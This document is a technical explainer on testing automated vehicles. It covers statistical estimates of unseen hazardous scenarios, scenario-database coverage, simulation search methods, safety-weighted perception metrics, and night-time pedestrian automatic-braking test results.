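If 40 types of encounter each appear exactly once among 1,000 recorded encounters, about 4% of future encounters will be of a type that is not in the recordings. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

The estimate works because any one of the 1,000 encounters can be treated as if it came after the other 999. It is then new exactly when its type occurs nowhere else, which is true of 40 of the encounters. More formally, a type with probability $p$ stays unseen in $n$ encounters with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected missing mass is $\sum p(1-p)^n$. The expected value of $m_1/n$ is $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is very slightly larger.

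The estimate does not show how many types are missing. The 4% could consist of 40 types that each make up one encounter in 1,000, or of 40,000 types that each make up one in a million. The number of types seen twice helps distinguish these cases, since the recordings should contain about 20 such types in the first case and almost none in the second.

Good-Turing needs no assumption about how common or rare the types are, but it does need others:

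- The encounters must be independent of each other and come from the traffic that customers will meet.
- Engineers must have a consistent rule for deciding when two encounters are of the same type.
- Traffic must not change between the recording and the use of the car.

Test driving easily breaks the first condition, for instance when the test cars share one route. To reduce another bias, an annex to ISO's 2019 text suggests telling test drivers that they are checking the sound system, so that they drive as they normally would. The same annex recommends trips to difficult places, such as Las Vegas at night for its many light sources, or Seoul at rush hour. Such trips are good for finding hazards, but engineers should leave the recordings out of the Good-Turing count unless they can correct for the choice of place.

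The estimate also depends on chance, since another sample of the same size could easily have contained 30 or 50 types seen once instead of 40. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this sensitivity "fragility" and proposes estimators that account for it.

The 4% covers both hazardous and harmless new types (areas 3 and 4), and most are harmless. If the car behaved hazardously in one of every 1,000 encounters with a new type, that would be 4 in every 100,000 encounters overall, but Good-Turing cannot estimate the one-in-1,000 rate. Engineers can avoid needing this rate by counting only failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next test produces a kind of failure that has not occurred before. Under one of the paper's definitions, a failure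 is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not deal with it. If 10 kinds of failure have each occurred once in 5,000 test drives, the estimated chance that the next drive produces a new kind is about 0.2%.

Engineers who recalculate this figure after every drive, and stop as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop only because they were lucky. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound that holds throughout testing with a chosen probability, however often engineers check it. They imagine a gambler who bets that the probability of a new failure is below, say, 1%. The gambler wins a little on every test without a new failure and loses much more on every test with one. If the true probability is 1% or higher, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence that the probability is lower.

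On a dataset of real sessions with AI coding agents, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than an uncorrected bound that is valid for a single check. The method should in principle carry over to driving, but drives along the same roads are harder to treat as independent than coding sessions. The method also assumes that the tested system stays the same.

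### When most surprises are rare ones

The number of types of unsafe surprise matters a great deal once engineers start fixing the ones they find. Koopman (2018), an autonomous vehicle safety researcher, compared two imaginary cars in slides for a NASA workshop. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drives a billion miles in testing.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
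| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

Two cars each have about 1,000 surprises during the test. Their makers do the same work, but the second car ends up only 1% better because its surprises have a heavy tail, in which very rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. Koopman calls the result a ceiling on testing, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that it could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

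The Good-Turing estimate would differ between the two cars even before any fixes. In the first car's log, almost no kind of surprise appears exactly once, so the estimated share of future surprises that will be of a new kind is close to zero. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%. A maker that keeps such a log can therefore see whether further fixes are likely to prevent many future surprises.

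The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide about the real world. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might cost more than any maker can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good. In that case the car needs a general defence against things it does not recognise, such as slowing down when its sensors disagree, because a longer list of scenarios would hardly help.

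### How complete are the recordings?

Hauer and colleagues turned the question into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They treat scenario types as football stickers and ask how many packets a collector must open to own every sticker. To allow for unseen types, they add one imaginary type with a chosen probability and scale down the probabilities of the others to make room. They then simulate random draws until every type has appeared, repeat this many times, and find the number of draws that was enough in, for instance, 99% of the runs. If the real recordings contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, they consider the list complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

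Their results for an invented motorway with 45 known types are close to what the zero-event rule for test drives would give:

| Probability of the imaginary type | Scenarios needed, simulated | Scenarios needed, zero-event rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 | 4,605 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 | 460,517 |

The known types hardly matter because they are much more common than the imaginary one. For the same reason, the 11% gap in the last row looks like a simulation error. Two of the four traffic distributions tested do give about 460,000.

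On this basis, 50,000 recorded scenarios would be enough for types that occur once in 10,000 scenarios, but far too few for types that occur once in 100,000. Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four distributions, including this one, so the figures illustrate the method but don't measure how complete any real database is. They add that more driving in flat areas will not reveal scenarios specific to mountains.

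Another weakness of the rule is that it limits how common any single missing type can be, but not how common the missing types are together, which Good-Turing estimates. A thousand missing types at 1 in 100,000 each would make up 1% of all traffic, and a database without them could still pass the test at 1 in 10,000.

Estimates of completeness also depend on how finely engineers divide traffic into categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, some of whom work at Audi, used a neural network to sort scenarios from highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. Their 2026 poster on the study compares catalogues of 64, 128 and 256 categories. The network used all of the categories in the first two and 253 in the third. Scenarios within a category are more alike in the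 finer catalogues, and the error in reconstructing unfamiliar scenarios from their category fell from 4.40 to 2.70. But finer categories occur less often, so the same recordings are further from complete. A manufacturer could make its database look more complete by using coarser categories, so a reviewer should ask who chose them and why.

A trained network may also need many examples of a type, rather than just one, to perform reliably on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends Good-Turing from conditions that never appear in the data to conditions that appear too rarely to support reliable performance.

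de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measured something more modest on the highD recordings, namely how much of the recorded traffic a list of scenario categories describes. The recordings cover more than 40,000 km of driving at six locations. Treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a car cutting in or a leading vehicle slowing down. They also defined 18 tags, for example "truck" or "at side, left lane". Every combination of tag and category occurred at least ten times, which sounds thorough.

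Yet the ten categories described only about 75% of the recorded moments. In the rest, there were no other vehicles, or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100% without revealing much about traffic. Another measure was more informative because it showed that some vehicles only 15 metres ahead in the same lane played no main part in any scenario. These vehicles were in front of the leading car, often in traffic jams, and a planner might well need to account for them.

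A more basic gap for SOTIF is the lack of images from a car's own camera, since the recordings contain the positions and speeds of vehicles as seen from a drone. A database could therefore describe every movement on these six stretches of motorway without including any case of glare. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found the same limit across studies that group scenarios automatically, whose claims of coverage are only as good as the variables chosen at the start.

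### Searching in simulation

Simulation lets engineers search for hazards instead of waiting for them to occur. The simplest method is random sampling. Engineers describe a cut-in by its gap, speeds and timing, draw these values from the distributions found in traffic, and run the driving software on each sample. If 10,000 runs produce no crash, the zero-event rule puts the crash rate below about 3 in 10,000 cut-ins at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the simulated car in simulated cut-ins, and most of the runs will have been uneventful.

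Importance sampling, the same weighting that high-yield test routes would need, makes better use of the runs. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap of less than 10 metres. Ten thousand random runs would include about ten of them. Engineers could instead draw half of the runs from this group, so that each of those runs counts as only 0.002 of a run. If 500 of the 5,000 close cut-ins end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimated rate is

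$$\frac{500 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Random sampling would have produced about one crash from the same number of runs, too few for a useful estimate. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) proposed that the approval of automated vehicles in Singapore use sampling biased towards the dangerous tails of the distributions.

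The correction is accurate only if the "one in 1,000" is accurate. The highD recordings contain 2,992 cut-ins in front of the car, so an event that rare would appear in them about three times. If the true frequency were one in 500, the true crash rate would be twice the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

Optimisation searches for crashes without estimating how often they would occur. The computer runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a crash, changes the scenario a little, and keeps the changes that brought the car closer to one. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, compares this to a video game that the player wins by making the car crash. This is probably the quickest way to find a weakness, but the crashes it finds may be very improbable, or ones that no driver could have avoided. A search that finds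 no crashes is weak evidence of safety, because the algorithm may have got stuck and the zero-event rule applies only to runs drawn at random from traffic.

Such searches can find only some of the scenarios in area 3. The 2023 review of scenario generation found that optimisation mostly produces hazardous scenarios, and that these can be new in their details even though the search starts from a known kind of scenario. An optimiser that varies gaps and speeds may discover an unexpectedly dangerous cut-in, but it will not add an object, such as a kangaroo, that the starting scenario lacks. Methods that combine scene elements can produce more unusual scenarios, but only from elements that somebody supplied. Methods based on recordings produce more realistic scenarios. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) uses such a method to address "unknown unsafe" scenarios, sampling critical motorway scenarios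 from recorded ones.

Computing capacity is a further limit. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the distance that a statistical road test would require into a number of scenarios, and found that it was about ten times the number engineers could feasibly simulate. Faster computers will have reduced that shortfall, but makers have to repeat much of the work for each software version. Hauer and colleagues illustrate why with a lane change into a tight gap. One version of the software changes lanes and comes too close to another car. A more cautious version stays in its lane, so the same scenario hardly tests it, and engineers have to search again for a gap that is difficult for the second version.

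More computing does not help with effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, the 2019 text mentions that snow thrown up by a snowplough can suddenly blind one or more sensors. If the simulator gives the planner the true position of every vehicle, even a million runs behind a snowplough will not reveal this problem. Engineers can add a model of the blinded sensor, but only if they have already thought of the scenario. The 2019 text then asks them to justify that the model represents the real phenomenon, and for that they need measurements from a real sensor in real snow.

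## Measuring perception errors by how dangerous they are

Engineers need to know how often and in what pattern a detector misses pedestrians, both to simulate it and to argue that it is good enough. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found that ISO's 2019 text lists aspects of perception to test but does not specify how to test them. A voting draft of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, required makers to report at least the rates of false negatives and false positives. These rates count all errors equally, although most do no harm, so researchers have proposed scores that give more weight to the dangerous ones.

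### Average precision

The usual score for a detector is average precision. It starts from a comparison of the detector's boxes with the marked ones, in which a reported box counts as correct if the two overlap enough. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, follow a common protocol in which the overlap must be at least 70% of the two boxes' combined volume. Two ratios describe the result:

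$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{reported boxes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{real objects}}.$$

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it covers all thresholds in one number. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes.

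Suppose a set of recordings shows five pedestrians. A detector outputs five boxes, which in descending order of confidence are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.4 and 0.75 at a recall of 0.6, so the average precision is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. The detector missed two pedestrians, and the score is the same whether they were on a distant pavement or directly in front of the car.

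The same problem arises with false positives. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that a detector that always reports a phantom object directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports a phantom 30 metres behind.

Many studies use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its own score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), also reflects how accurate the correct boxes are:

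$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{mAP} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,e_k)\bigr)\right],$$

where the $e_k$ are the average errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as "parked". A box one metre too far away still costs as much as a box one metre too near, although only the first makes the car brake late.

### Ten missed frames

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a child steps into the road. The system takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car needs

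$$13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 8} \approx 7 + 12 = 19\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If the child is 22 metres away, the car stops 3 metres short. Now suppose the camera delivers 20 frames a second and the detector misses the child in the first ten. The car covers another 7 metres before it starts to react, and hits the child at about 29 km/h.

The car travels 0.7 metres per frame, so the 3-metre margin allows for four missed frames but not five. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the child in the first five frames is $0.01^5$, or one in 10 billion. If instead each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average. The probability is then $0.01 \times 0.9^4$, or about one in 150, although the recall is still 99%.

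Real detectors tend to miss an object in several consecutive frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings that last from one frame to the next. It gives the example of a distant black car that reflects too little lidar light. The car will still be black and distant a twentieth of a second later, so the detector will probably miss it again.

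A tracker, which is software that links detections over time, can bridge short gaps. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car from its list only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. But a tracker cannot help with a child whom the detector has not yet found, and it may add to the delay. Schreier and colleagues' software passed an object to the planner only once it had tracked the object for four consecutive frames. At 20 frames a second, the car in the example would travel another 2 metres during the last three of those frames.

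*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) gives some idea of how long a gap in detection a car can tolerate. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in motorway traffic, the following car crashed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. ISO 21448 does not cover attacks, but a controller reacts the same way to a missing detection whatever the cause.

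### Weighting errors by distance

The simplest correction is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance when calculating average precision. A child 10 metres away then counts five times as much as a car 50 metres away.

Whether the detector places a box too near or too far also matters. Suppose a car occupies the road from 10 to 14 metres ahead, and the detector places its box one metre too near or too far. In both cases the overlap is 3 metres out of a combined 5, or 0.6. But the box that is too far away leaves the nearest metre of the car in space the planner treats as free road.

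Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a modified overlap called EC-IoU. Each point of the real object $G$ has the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\rho$ is the point's distance from the automated car and $\rho_G$ is the distance of the object's centre. If $W$ is an area weighted in this way and $A$ an ordinary area, the score for a predicted box $P$ is

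$$\text{EC-IoU} = \frac{W(P \cap G)}{W(G) + A(P) - A(P \cap G)}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the box that is too near scores about 0.65 and the box that is too far about 0.55.

The same team's stricter measure, USC, is the product of two factors. One is the share of the real object that the predicted box covers in the view from the car. The other is a distance ratio,

$$\left(\prod_{i}\min\left(1, \frac{d_{G,i}}{d_{P,i}}\right)\right)^{1/3},$$

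calculated from the distances of the box's nearest point and its two outermost visible corners. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", which must be a mistake because the accompanying explanation only works with "min". The ratio is 1 for the box that is too near and about 0.91 for the one that is too far. A detector could achieve a perfect USC by placing every box just in front of the bumper, and the car would never move. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC with NDS to obtain a combined score, NDS-USC.

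The new scores change some comparisons. On nuScenes, the camera detector PETR beat another, PGD, by more than three points on NDS, but PGD led by 64.19 to 64.10 on NDS-USC. The 2026 study also tested a detector that combines a car's lidar with roadside lidar at an intersection near Munich. The roadside data raised mAP, measured from the car's viewpoint, from 56.98 to 67.49. When EC-IoU replaced ordinary overlap, the score rose only from 55.09 to 55.76, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car.

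### Weighting errors by the braking they require

The danger an object poses depends on its speed as well as its distance. Engineers often use the time to collision, $R/\Delta v$, where $R$ is the distance to the object and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the gap closes. This works for real traffic but is ambiguous for perception errors, because the same short time to collision causes needless braking if the object is a phantom but may lead to a crash if it is a real car that the system missed.

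Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore measure the two kinds of error separately. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each frame and take the highest value. If the object is stationary, the required braking is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - v\,t_r)},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $t_r$ its reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a missed car 30 metres ahead requires 3.7 m/s², which is firm braking. At 15 metres it requires 8.9 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking it would require by the time it lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for nothing.

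They applied both measures to three perception systems. The table shows the results for cars in nuScenes. A car missed over several frames counts once, and a missed car is "critical" if it would require braking of at least 4 m/s².

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total needless speed loss (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
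| Critical missed cars | 696 | 764 | 919 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer or required harder braking, so they would have caused a greater total loss of speed. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint had the greater loss, at 12,025 m/s compared with 5,315 m/s for AB3DMOT. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms on nuScenes but the most critical misses, so the choice between the systems depends on which error a maker considers worse.

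Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors, depending on the system, dataset and measure. This supports the idea that raw error counts overstate the danger. The number of errors above the thresholds is much less certain. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the ego vehicle and the object could collide within five seconds under moderate acceleration in any direction. This check does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were not in the ego vehicle's path. A narrower check, which moves each vehicle along a single predicted path, reduced critical misses of cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47.

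The speed losses are not realistic either. The worst phantom has a loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h) because the car in the recording never braked for it, so the calculation kept adding up the braking that the phantom supposedly required. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their measures to find failures worth a closer look, not to certify a car as safe. That seems right, because two reasonable checks differ by a factor of more than 60, which is far too much for a safety argument.

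### Comparing planned paths

Philion and colleagues introduced another approach, which is to measure how much an error changes what the car plans to do. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the objects that the detector $A$ finds in the sensor data $s$. The planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories. For each moment up to four seconds ahead, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of road. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

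$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\bigr),$$

where $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position after a time $\Delta$. The divergence $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum P \ln(P/Q)$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Suppose the planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. With the child in view, it gives stopping a probability of 90% and driving on 10%. If the detector misses the child, these probabilities swap, and the divergence is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If it misses a parked car that does not affect the plan, the divergence is zero. This measure does not require anyone to decide in advance how much distance or speed should matter.

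But a phantom child that changes the probabilities from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10% also gives a PKL of 1.76, because PKL measures how much the plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous. In one nuScenes scene, a detector reported a phantom directly in front of the car, so the truck ahead seemed to be reversing and the planner expected the car to stop. This was that detector's worst result in the validation data and is a serious error, but the likely consequence is needless braking.

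Philion and colleagues asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. Some respondents' comments suggested that they had not understood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger, not whether the errors lead to crashes.

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL's rank correlation with mAP was 0.93 over all entries but only 0.47 among the best (mAP above 0.45). The choice of score therefore matters most when a maker is comparing good detectors.

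PKL also improved at night. The camera detector MonoDIS had an mAP of 0.30 over all scenes but only 0.08 at night, when it found very little, yet its median PKL improved from 1.79 to 1.22 (lower is better). Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A good PKL can therefore reflect emptier roads. Engineers should compare PKL only between detectors on the same recordings, and should not take a good average at night as evidence that a detector will find the few pedestrians who are there.

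### Calibration

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its boxes are correct, so that 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Average precision does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score leaves average precision unchanged but lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.49, so that box falls below a threshold of 0.5.

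Engineers usually measure calibration by sorting the boxes into groups of similar confidence. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ boxes, with average confidence $c_b$ and hit rate $h_b$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert h_b - c_b\rvert.$$

Suppose 800 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 and 720 of them are correct, while another 200 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 80 are correct. The first group is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 0.2, so the overall error is only 0.04, even though the second group might contain most of the pedestrians. A maker should therefore calculate the error separately for each class, distance and lighting condition that matters for safety.

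Poor calibration also makes it harder to compare detectors. Kaul and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.1 for all three systems, and acknowledge that this produces different balances between misses and phantoms because the detectors are calibrated differently. In Guo and colleagues' data, the threshold that gave the best PKL for cars was 0.3 with one detector and 0.5 with another.

Even perfect calibration leaves two gaps. If the detector produces no box for an object, there is no confidence score, so the calibration error does not include that object. The calibration error, like average precision, also treats each frame separately, so it is the same whether wrong boxes are scattered or occur in consecutive frames.

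### From perception errors to collisions

A perception error model replaces the sensors and the detector in a simulation. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write it as

$$\text{perceived world} = W + \varepsilon,$$

where $W$ is the true state of the surroundings and $\varepsilon$ is a random error with the same statistics as the real system's errors. The simulator does not have to produce realistic camera images, so engineers can run many more scenarios.

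The calculation for the child in the road is a small model of this kind. It can also be used to work out the error rate that a vehicle-level target requires. If a child steps out 22 metres ahead once every million km, the detector whose misses come in runs causes one collision per 150 million km. If its misses were independent, it would cause one per 10 quadrillion km. An error model with the right miss rate but the wrong pattern over time would therefore be useless for predicting the collision rate.

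Yan and colleagues model missed detections as a Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends on whether the detector is currently missing the object, and add random noise to the measurements. For a simplified cruise control, they derive conditions under which the average squared deviation from the intended distance and speed stays below a fixed limit. They prove this mathematically instead of estimating it from a finite number of simulations. But a limit on the average still allows an occasional deviation large enough to cause a crash.

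Engineers can also inject perception errors to find out which kinds are most dangerous. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with injected errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantoms, delays and errors in an object's angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A gradual error in position reduced the minimum distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. That result might differ on a motorway, where a small error in distance matters more because vehicles travel faster.

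Some collision estimates are made without simulation. Liao and colleagues (2026) estimate that better perception from roadside sensors would reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between perception score and collisions, and a typical spread of 5 points in the score. If the spread were 10 points, the reduction would be half as large. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. The estimate is too sensitive to them to support a safety argument.

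### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

Two teams tested scores against closed-loop driving, in which the car acts on what it perceives. Schreier and colleagues connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planner in the CARLA simulator and drove 36 routes through dense city traffic. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, tested 12 camera detectors in a simulated car with AEB driving to a parking space. In each of 100 runs per detector, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with collisions, where 1 is the maximum.

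| Score | City driving, 16 detectors | Parking, 12 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by distance | 0.955 | Not tested |
| Change in planned path | 0.770 | Not tested |
| NDS-USC | Not tested | 0.925 |

Average precision did better in city driving than its critics might expect. The change in the planned path did worst, even though Schreier and colleagues calculated it with the planner that drove the car. They measured this change as the average distance between the two planned paths, not with PKL, which might have done better. Weighting by distance improved the correlation with collisions but weakened the correlation with overall driving performance, because it favours cautious cars that complete less of their route.

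Neither experiment settles which score is best. The 16 detectors were eight designs at two stages of training each, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, a measured correlation of 0.903 would be compatible with true values from about 0.74 to 0.97. In the parking study, ten of the twelve detectors were retrained versions of PGD. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the scores from the same drives in which the collisions happened. Predicting collisions on new roads is harder. Both studies took place entirely in simulation.

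In 2026, Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans a path. Averaged over ten training runs, the rate at which planned paths collided with other road users fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but NDS also fell, from 52.43 to 51.46, so choosing by NDS would have favored the version with more collisions. The test used nuScenes recordings, in which other road users do not react and the car does not drive the planned path.

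Changing the planner can undo the benefit of a better detector. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) warned that scores like PKL might vary drastically with the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) fed the same detections to two planners in closed-loop simulation to test the effect on driving. When given the true objects instead of detections, one planner completed 89.7% of the test events successfully and the other only 56.8%, so many of the second planner's failures had causes other than perception. A method that improved three detectors helped the first planner with all three, mainly by preventing collisions, but helped the second with only two.

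A maker that replaces its planner therefore cannot assume that its old ranking of detectors still holds, even if the detectors have not changed. It has to repeat at least some of the closed-loop tests, which are slow. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the scores for a detector and three days to test it in the simulator.

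## Controlled tests of perception in difficult conditions

In a controlled test, engineers choose a triggering condition in advance and measure how the system responds to it. For example, they might drive a car towards the same pedestrian dummy by day and at night, at the same speed and on the same road. If the car brakes only by day, darkness very probably caused the failure at night. The test doesn't measure how often drivers meet pedestrians in the dark, so engineers have to get that from traffic data.

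### Pedestrian dummies after dark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its first ratings of pedestrian braking at night in August 2022. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, "superior", and more than half earned "basic" or no credit. The vehicles without credit slowed little or not at all before hitting the pedestrian dummy in several scenarios, with both low and high beams.

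*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) gives the result of every run in a similar test. An adult dummy crossed a dry road at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. At night there was no street lighting and the car used its low beams. The driver held the accelerator steady until the car gave a collision warning, then released it within half a second and did not brake. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

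| | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs without slowing. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of the 20 runs in which it wore ordinary clothing. AAA used only cars that showed no sign of a malfunction, and had dealers calibrate the sensors on every car except the Tesla, which its maker says does not need it. The remaining collisions therefore look like performance insufficiencies rather than faults.

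Some collisions were avoided by much smaller margins than others, which a count of avoided collisions does not show. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Camry began to brake about 13 metres away and stopped at least 1.4 metres short. The Tesla warned its driver slightly earlier than the Camry did, but applied its emergency brakes only about 3 metres from the dummy. In the four runs without contact, it missed the dummy by 26 to 46 centimetres.

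In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because its electric motor brakes the car when the driver releases the accelerator. This prevented a collision in three runs, but only because the driver reacted to the warning. In the other two runs, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

Five runs are also very few. A car that hits the dummy 45% of the time has a 5% chance of avoiding it five times in a row. The Camry stayed at least 1.3 metres from the dummy in all 20 runs, by day and at night, and those margins are better evidence than its perfect score.

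Low light remains a problem for recent models. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, proposed giving large carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to comply with its new automatic emergency braking rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The rule is more demanding than AAA's test because it requires systems to activate at up to 145 km/h. NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking, which could increase if makers tune their systems to brake more readily.

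In October 2026, IIHS (2026) rated 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups, two of which had no automatic braking. Only two vans earned "good" for avoiding pedestrians. Several vehicles, including the Ford F-350 and the Ram 3500, had more difficulty with a child dummy in daylight than with an adult dummy at night. In some runs the system detected the child dummy at a distance but lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS suspects this was caused by the combination of a small dummy, a tall front end and sensors mounted near the rear-view mirror.

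### Reflective clothing

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) varied clothing and street lighting. Three 2023 cars drove at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore white, black, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show the movements of a walking body. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing.

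The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The Forester stopped completely in all but one trial, so each car probably had around 50 trials, or about four for each combination of clothing and light.

With the dummy in black and no street lighting, the CR-V did not slow with its low beams on, but slowed by 40% with its high beams on. The CX-5 slowed by 30% with low beams and 68% with high beams. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore the reflective strips, which are meant to help human drivers recognise a person. More street lighting helped the CX-5 when the dummy wore black, but the effects of lighting and clothing were otherwise inconsistent.

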